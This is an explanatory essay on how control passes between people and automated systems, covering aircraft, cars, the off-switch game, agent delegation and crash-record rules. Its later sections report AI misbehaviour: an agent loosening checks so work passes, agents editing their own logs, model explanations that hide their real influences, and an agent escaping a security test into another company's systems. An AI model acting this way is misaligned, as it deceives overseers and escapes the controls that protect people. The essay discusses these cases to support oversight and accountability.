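The US Air Force has an automatic system, in service on the F-16 since 2014, that prevents fighter jets from flying into the ground. The computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, and at the last moment for a safe recovery, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers put doing no harm first and not impeding the pilot second, both ahead of avoiding collisions. The pilot can override the system and gets control back once the aircraft is safe. The system doesn't account for other aircraft, and it can't save a jet that is too slow or too badly damaged to climb. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016.

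MCAS, an automatic trim system on Boeing's 737 MAX, lacked these restraints. It pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it could do so repeatedly. Pulling back on the control column didn't stop it, although that had stopped the automatic trim on earlier 737s. Pilots could counter it with switches on the column or cut off power to the trim motor, but Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals. Two aircraft crashed after false sensor readings, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's redesigned system compares two sensors and acts only once for each event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column.

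The Air Force's system waits until a pilot would have almost no time left to act, so it seldom intervenes when the pilot is paying attention. MCAS could intervene when the pilots were flying correctly and keep counteracting their attempts to recover. Both systems could take control, and engineers believed both would make flying safer. The systems differed in how much evidence they needed before intervening, how long they kept control, and whether the pilot knew how to stop them.

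### The off-switch game

An AI might have a reason of its own to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell made this argument in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The robot wants what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. Let $U$ be the action's value to the human. Acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows $U$ and permits only good actions, letting the human decide is worth

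$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)],$$

which is never less than either of the others.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is $7 - 3 = 4$. If it lets the human decide, the expected value is 7, because the human will block the action when it is bad. The difference of 3 is the value of the human's knowledge. If the robot were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by asking.

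The argument weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability $e$, whichever way $U$ turns out, letting the human decide is worth

$$7(1-e) - 3e = 7 - 10e.$$

This is greater than 4 only if $e$ is below 0.3, the robot's error rate if it always acted. So the robot defers only to someone who errs less often than it does, and the decision again depends on who is more competent. Delay weakens the argument further. If waiting for an answer lowers the expected value by more than 3, the robot should act even when the human is always right.

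An AI is most dangerous when it is wrongly certain about what people want. It then has no incentive to ask them, even though this is when they most need to stop it. Uncertainty gives a well-designed AI a good reason to defer, but people shouldn't rely on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty to keep the off switch working.

### Software agents in 2026

A software agent can usually wait for permission, so acting without it is harder to excuse than it is for a self-driving car. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a model should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, but a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires agents to stay within an agreed scope that covers acceptable side effects and when to stop for approval.

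*Think Before You Act* (2026), a research proposal, proposes that an agent should stop and pass the decision to a person if a rule prohibits the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if the agent can't tell whether the action is allowed. The irreversibility test covers a wide range of actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* counts sending an external email as irreversible, along with deleting a database. If an agent stopped before every email, its user would soon learn to approve without reading. It makes more sense to consider reversibility together with how much is at stake, which the same framework lists as a separate feature of a task.

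That framework, from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority and responsibility as well as work. It uses a concept from research on organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current AI systems, this is roughly everything that safety training doesn't block. When agents delegate in a chain, a small misunderstanding can therefore pass all the way down unchallenged. Under the framework, agents should sometimes question a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context, or ask a human to verify it. This doesn't mean more questions are always better, and how an agent should recognise such requests is still an open problem.

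Users can't be relied on to notice problems that the agent doesn't report. *Babysitting AI Agents* analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted the complaints about how agents had handled delegated work into 23 types of failure, including exceeding their authority, misreporting what they had done, and using up time and money without making progress. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. The study didn't measure what users actually miss, and people who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable. Still, the ratings count against leaving an agent in control on the assumption that its user will step in when something serious goes wrong.

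When an agent does ask, it has to ask in time and give the person enough information to decide. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a request may come after the meaningful decision has been made. If an agent has spent an hour rewriting a program around a new database, it is too late to ask whether to install the database. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends that the agent save its state so that work can resume from the same point, and pass on the original goal in the user's words, what it has done so far, why it stopped and a suggested next step clearly labelled as a suggestion. This information serves the same purpose as telling a driver "stopped vehicle ahead", and a person who receives it can fairly take responsibility for what happens next.

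Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that modern agents could use the older research on transferring control to choose between acting, asking and handing back. The agents would also have to consider factors that the older models left out, such as whether an action is reversible and what the user has permitted. For example, an assistant may be allowed to move a routine appointment but shouldn't cancel an important meeting. Two decades earlier, Tambe's own software assistant, Friday, had cancelled a meeting with the director of his division.

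### Competence and authority

In the earlier example with invented crash rates, the AI crashed on 2% of trips and the human on 5%. An AI that followed only the basic rule would take the wheel from Jane on every trip, even if she had said she wanted to drive. Most people would object, even though the AI is right about the risk. Similarly, a surgeon may be much more likely than a patient to choose the best treatment, but still needs the patient's consent to operate.

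The case for letting the AI take control anyway is strongest in emergencies. An unconscious pilot can't give permission, but almost certainly would if they could. A person's wishes also count for less when other people are in danger. Jane may accept an extra risk for herself, but she has no right to impose it on a pedestrian because she prefers to do the braking. Leaving a worse driver in control is also a choice that can hurt people.

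However, an AI that compares itself with Jane has to assess its own ability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. If one car overestimates its ability, every car with the same software does too. The AI may also misunderstand what Jane wants from the trip, since she might be practising for a test or simply enjoy driving. If people can't take control back from a mistaken AI, they also lose the means of correcting all its other mistakes.

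Surveys suggest that people distinguish doing a task from having final authority over it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than anything to do with their health. In their own words, many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or final authority. Those who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. *Assistant or Actor?* cites research by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control when they chose to delegate, while delegation started by the system could provoke resistance. These preferences don't settle who ought to have authority, but a system that ignores them will misjudge what its users have agreed to.

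An AI could reasonably combine the two considerations by using authority to determine which controllers are allowed and competence to choose among them. It would choose the option with the least expected harm from those that the person or the law has permitted, much as Friday's users could rule out certain actions in advance. Mirsky and colleagues make the related point that an agent may learn how to earn more autonomy, but this is no substitute for respecting the limits its user has set.

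An AI that may need to take control in an emergency should have permission beforehand. A legislature can require automatic braking, and an air force can tell its pilots exactly when the computer will pull the plane up. The permission should be narrow, and the AI should return control to the person as soon as the danger has passed. If nobody has given permission and there is no time to ask, the AI should take the smallest step that keeps the person's options open. An agent that sees its user about to delete the only copy of a company's records could hold the command for a minute and ask for confirmation. It shouldn't revoke the user's access, even if it is sure the user is making a mistake.

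## What should be recorded when control changes hands?

To judge Jane's choice after a crash, an investigator has to establish who was in control, who decided that, what each party knew, what other options were available, and what each party was supposed to be doing. A log of who was driving covers only the first of these. In the Tempe crash, it would have shown that Uber's software was driving, but not the operator's phone use or Uber's decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking.

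A driver can press the accelerator while the software steers, so a useful record covers control of steering, acceleration and braking separately. It should also name the feature in use, since that determines what the person had to do.

The record should separate measurements from what people worked out later. For example, the time at which Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg is a measurement, but the police calculation that an attentive operator could have stopped in time is a reconstruction that depends on assumptions about how quickly such an operator reacts. Each reconstruction should be recorded with its author, date and assumptions. Some entries that look like measurements are interpretations. "Driver attentive" may only mean that a sensor detected a hand on the wheel, in which case the log should record that instead.

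### What a car has to log

UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a data storage system for automated driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) compares this kind of recorder to an aircraft's black box. According to the copy of the regulation published by MarkLines, the car must log every time the system switches on or off, every transition demand, every emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre, severe failures and detected collisions. If the driver ended automated driving, the car must also log whether she used the off switch, the steering, the brake or the accelerator. If the car issued a transition demand, it must log whether the cause was a planned event, an unplanned one, a system failure or an unavailable driver.

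Each entry has a time in whole seconds, accurate to within one second, which is too coarse for many takeovers. When Jane met the stationary lorry, she took over 2.7 seconds after the request. If both timestamps could be off by a second either way, her takeover could appear to have come 0.7 to 4.7 seconds after it. Errors from a single clock would mostly cancel out, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

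The log has no separate entry for a refusal. If Jane ignores a request to take over, the log shows a transition demand and later a minimal risk manoeuvre, so an investigator can tell that she didn't take over but not whether she noticed the signal. The regulation doesn't require the car to log any estimate of risk either.

After a crash, investigators must be able to retrieve at least the last 30 seconds of entries alongside the data from the ordinary crash recorder. If nothing changed in that time, they can retrieve the record of when the system last switched on or off during that drive. This matters because the decision to let the car drive may have come long before the emergency.

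Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the broader UN regulation on automated driving to 24 June 2026. Once in force, the regulation will require more data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the UN's recommendations for these recorders include a continuous record of the car's motion and sensor information around events such as collisions. A correction summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) makes images mandatory from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after it. Images would help show what a driver could have seen, but they could begin after the driver had already ignored a transition demand, because a car under Regulation No. 157 normally waits at least ten seconds after the demand before it starts to stop.

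The recorder's purpose helps explain these gaps. Session notes published by GlobalAutoRegs show that the UN's working party agreed that people could use the data to settle liability, but that this was not the main goal.

### The seconds before impact

A record that covers only the moment of collision can lead investigators to identify the wrong controller, as it might in the 16 Tesla crashes where Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than a second before impact. A longer record can also mislead them if it contains the wrong information. NHTSA had further data for eleven of those crashes. In all eleven, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Among the drivers whose cars had kept logs, only two had received an alert about their attention in the last five minutes. NHTSA took this as a sign that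 drivers could satisfy Autopilot's checks without being ready to act, but another investigator could read "hands on wheel, no alerts" as a description of an attentive driver.

Sometimes the driver takes control without knowing it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a detailed review of 446 crashes. In 55 of them, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, by turning the wheel hard enough to override it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds later. In a later preliminary review of 20 crashes of cars with Tesla's recall fix, NHTSA still classed five as this kind. A log of only the state at impact would show the driver steering. To judge the driver, an investigator also needs to know that the software had been steering moments earlier, what ended that, and whether the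 car made the change obvious.

American crash reporting covers a longer period before the crash. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies must report certain crashes if an automated system of level 2 or above was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. "Engaged" includes rejected attempts to switch the system on. A company has five days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed away, but only if the car has a system of level 3 or above.

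The 30-second rule identifies crashes worth examining, but it doesn't show that automation caused them. For example, a driver could switch Autopilot off and run a red light 25 seconds later. NHTSA's 2024 review included 510 crashes reported under earlier versions of the order. The agency set aside 197 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully engaged, or the evidence was unclear.

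The reports also miss crashes, because a company can only report those it hears about. Tesla's cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and an airbag deploys in only 18% of crashes reported to American police. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked relied mainly on customers' claims, so a company with more reports may have better data rather than more crashes.

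### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies beyond driving. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, disregard or override their output, and stop them. The general logging rule doesn't require a record of each override and the reasons for it, so a company could comply and still be unable to explain why an employee had left the AI in charge.

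These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original date for the stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle regulations.

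### A declined takeover request

None of these rules would produce a record with enough information to answer all five questions. The example below, whose events and figures are invented, is meant to include enough. Jane is reading while her level 3 car drives along a motorway, and the car reaches roadworks that aren't on its map.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| In control beforehand | Automated driving system, software version 8.2. Jane switched it on at 14:05:12 |
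| Expected of each | System: do all the driving and request a takeover in time. Jane: may read, but must be able to take over on request |
| Trigger | 14:32:06.9: lane markings missing 600 m ahead; speed 90 km/h |
| Options open | Jane takes over, or the car stops in its lane. The system may not drive through the roadworks |
| Estimated chance of an injury crash, stored at 14:32:06.9 | Jane takes over: 0.4% (90% range 0.1% to 1.5%). Car stops: 0.6% (0.2% to 2%) |
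| Basis for estimates | Takeovers by other drivers who had been reading, and earlier stops on similar roads. No data on Jane |
| Warning given | 14:32:07.0: sound, seat vibration and the message "Roadworks ahead, take over". Louder from 14:32:11.0. No risk figures on display |
| Response | Eyes towards the road from 14:32:08.6. No contact with wheel or pedals |
| Fallback | 14:32:17.0: hazard lights on, braking begins. Stationary at 14:32:29.5, about 190 m before the roadworks |
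| Added later: outcome | 14:32:44: a van hit the stationary car. Jane broke her wrist |
| Added later: Jane's statement, next day | She saw the cones and thought the car could stop more safely than she could steer through them |

The car stored its estimates 37 seconds before the van hit it, so the crash can't have influenced them. The estimates for the two options were close, and their ranges largely overlapped. The crash therefore gives little reason to call Jane's choice a bad one, although letting the car stop on a motorway looks careless in hindsight. An expert's estimate reduced the effect of hindsight in the flood experiment, and the stored figures can reduce it in the same way, without anyone having to produce them after the event.

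The figures can't show what Jane knew, because they were in the car's memory and she never saw them. They are evidence of how risky her choice was rather than why she made it. To work out her reasons, an investigator has to look at the warning, the view ahead and her statement, which she made after the crash and which hindsight may have shaped. The figures also can't establish that either option was safe enough. If the manufacturer could have detected the roadworks a kilometre earlier, both risks might have been much lower.

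### An override by the AI

In the second specimen, also invented, Jane is driving in town and the car's emergency braking system takes over.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| In control beforehand | Jane: steering, accelerator and brakes. Emergency braking system monitoring, software version 8.2 |
| Expected of each | Jane: drive and watch the road. System: warn, then brake if a collision is imminent and Jane hasn't braked |
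| Trigger | 17:05:41.0: pedestrian walking quickly towards the kerb 32 m ahead; speed 50 km/h |
| Warning given | 17:05:41.1: sound and red light |
| Response before the override | Foot off the accelerator at 17:05:41.9. No braking |
| Options open | Leave Jane in control, or brake fully |
| Estimated chance of hitting the pedestrian, stored at 17:05:42.1 | Jane stays in control: 35% (90% range 15% to 60%). System brakes: 2% (0.5% to 6%) |
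| Estimated chance that a car behind hits Jane's, stored at 17:05:42.1 | Jane stays in control: 1% (0.3% to 3%). System brakes: 4% (1% to 10%) |
| Basis for estimates | Drivers of this model in similar situations, and track tests of the braking system. No data on Jane |
| Decision and stated reason | 17:05:42.2: full braking. "Collision imminent, driver not braking" |
| Response after the override | Jane pressed the brake at 17:05:42.5 |
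| Fallback | Jane could cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator hard, and did neither. Stationary at 17:05:43.9. Jane regained full control at 17:05:45.9 |
| Added later: outcome | The pedestrian stopped at the kerb. The car behind hit Jane's at low speed. No injuries |

The record lists the two harms separately because a bump from behind is far less serious than hitting a pedestrian. A single figure for "crash risk" would hide this difference and might make the override look much less worthwhile than it was.

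Jane pressed the brake 0.3 seconds after the system did. If she had been braking alone from that moment, at 8 m/s², the car would have reached the pedestrian's expected path at

$$\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 11.2} \approx 3.7 \text{ metres per second},$$

or about 13 km/h. But she may have pressed the pedal only because she felt the car slowing. An override changes the behaviour of the person it replaces, and so spoils some of the best evidence about what that person would have done.

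### When the system describes itself

The system that took control from Jane also produced the estimate that justified doing so. Suppose her real chance of hitting the pedestrian was 5%. After 1,000 overrides like this one, the stored estimates would imply that the system had prevented 330 collisions, when the true number was about 30. The results on the road would look the same whether or not the estimates were right, because the system braked every time and nobody saw what the drivers would have done. This error could arise without the designers intending it, for example, if they trained the system on unusually slow drivers.

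For a simple braking system, the stated reason can be the condition in the code that set off the brakes, which an engineer can check. When an agent built on a language model gives a reason, it generates more text, which may leave out what influenced the decision. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then often chose the first option themselves, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, when a hint had changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's explanation mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a record should label such a reason as the agent's own account, as it would label Jane's statement, because people also misreport their reasons.

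Regulation No. 157 requires protection against manipulation but leaves the method open. One method is tamper-evident storage, in which the recorder gives each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If anyone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match, and a regulator who holds a recent code can detect the change. This protects the record only after the system has written it, so it doesn't correct an estimate that was already biased.

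Checking the estimates for bias takes many cases. Of 1,000 stops to which the system had assigned a 0.6% risk, about six should end in an injury crash. If 20 do, the estimates are too low. However, this tests the estimates only for the controller that was in charge, so no number of overrides can show whether 35% was right for Jane. A manufacturer could test that figure by running the system in cars that people drive and storing its estimates without letting it act on them. This has to happen early, because once there is good evidence that the system saves lives, preventing it from acting is hard to defend.

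For a single crash, engineers can replay the scene in simulation with the other controller in charge, as Waymo's researchers did for cases where operators took over. This requires the sensor data and the exact software version, not just a log of events. A simulated human is a model built on assumptions, so an outside investigator should be able to change them and rerun the simulation.

### Records of what agents do

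Software agents make records easier to collect but also harder to trust, because an agent with enough access may be able to change its own logs. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, and either would hide evidence that the scientists need. A human who did this would risk their career, but an AI has none to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this "accountability asymmetry".

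DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action not be its only approver and auditor. For example, an agent could propose a change, a separate system or a person could approve it, and a recorder that the agent can't write to could store both steps. If the approver is a copy of the same model, it may make the same mistake. The amount of checking should depend on what the agent can change and how hard the change is to undo.

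A complete list of an agent's actions can still leave out the most important decision. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. No human directed each step. But OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. People made these decisions, which gave the agent control, before it took its first action. The record should therefore begin before the agent starts running, and include who gave it its task, permissions and limits, and what they expected to contain it.

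### Who may see the record

A record detailed enough to judge Jane also shows where she was, when, and perhaps what she was reading. United Nations rules for ordinary crash recorders exclude the vehicle's identity, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. Regulation No. 157 offers a compromise for data that investigators retrieve together with the crash recorder's. If national law requires it, each entry omits the date and time and instead shows how long before the crash recorder's trigger the event occurred. An investigator can still tell that Jane had ten seconds to respond without learning the date or time of day. CLEPA, the suppliers' European association, also objects to excessive data retention in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

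The American reporting order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The last two are among the most useful for judging whether the system should have been in control. In October 2025, Teslas stopped on freeways in Arizona and Florida and other vehicles ran into them, with a death in each crash. According to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*, the website Electrek matched both crashes to redacted reports indicating that a level 2 system had been active within 30 seconds of impact. The public can't tell from those reports whether the software or the driver stopped the car.

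Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full record may show competitors how a company's software works. But regulators and courts should receive the whole record, because they can examine confidential material without publishing it. The public needs enough information to compare systems, including whether each one was operating where it was designed to, but doesn't need to know who the driver was.

The person whose choice is in question has the strongest claim to see the record. Draft UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let people see on the car's display when automated driving switched on and off, with restrictions on the timestamps. To defend herself after the crash at the roadworks, Jane would also need the warning, the estimates and the timing of the fallback. Without a right to them, she would have to rely on a manufacturer that may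 be trying to blame her.
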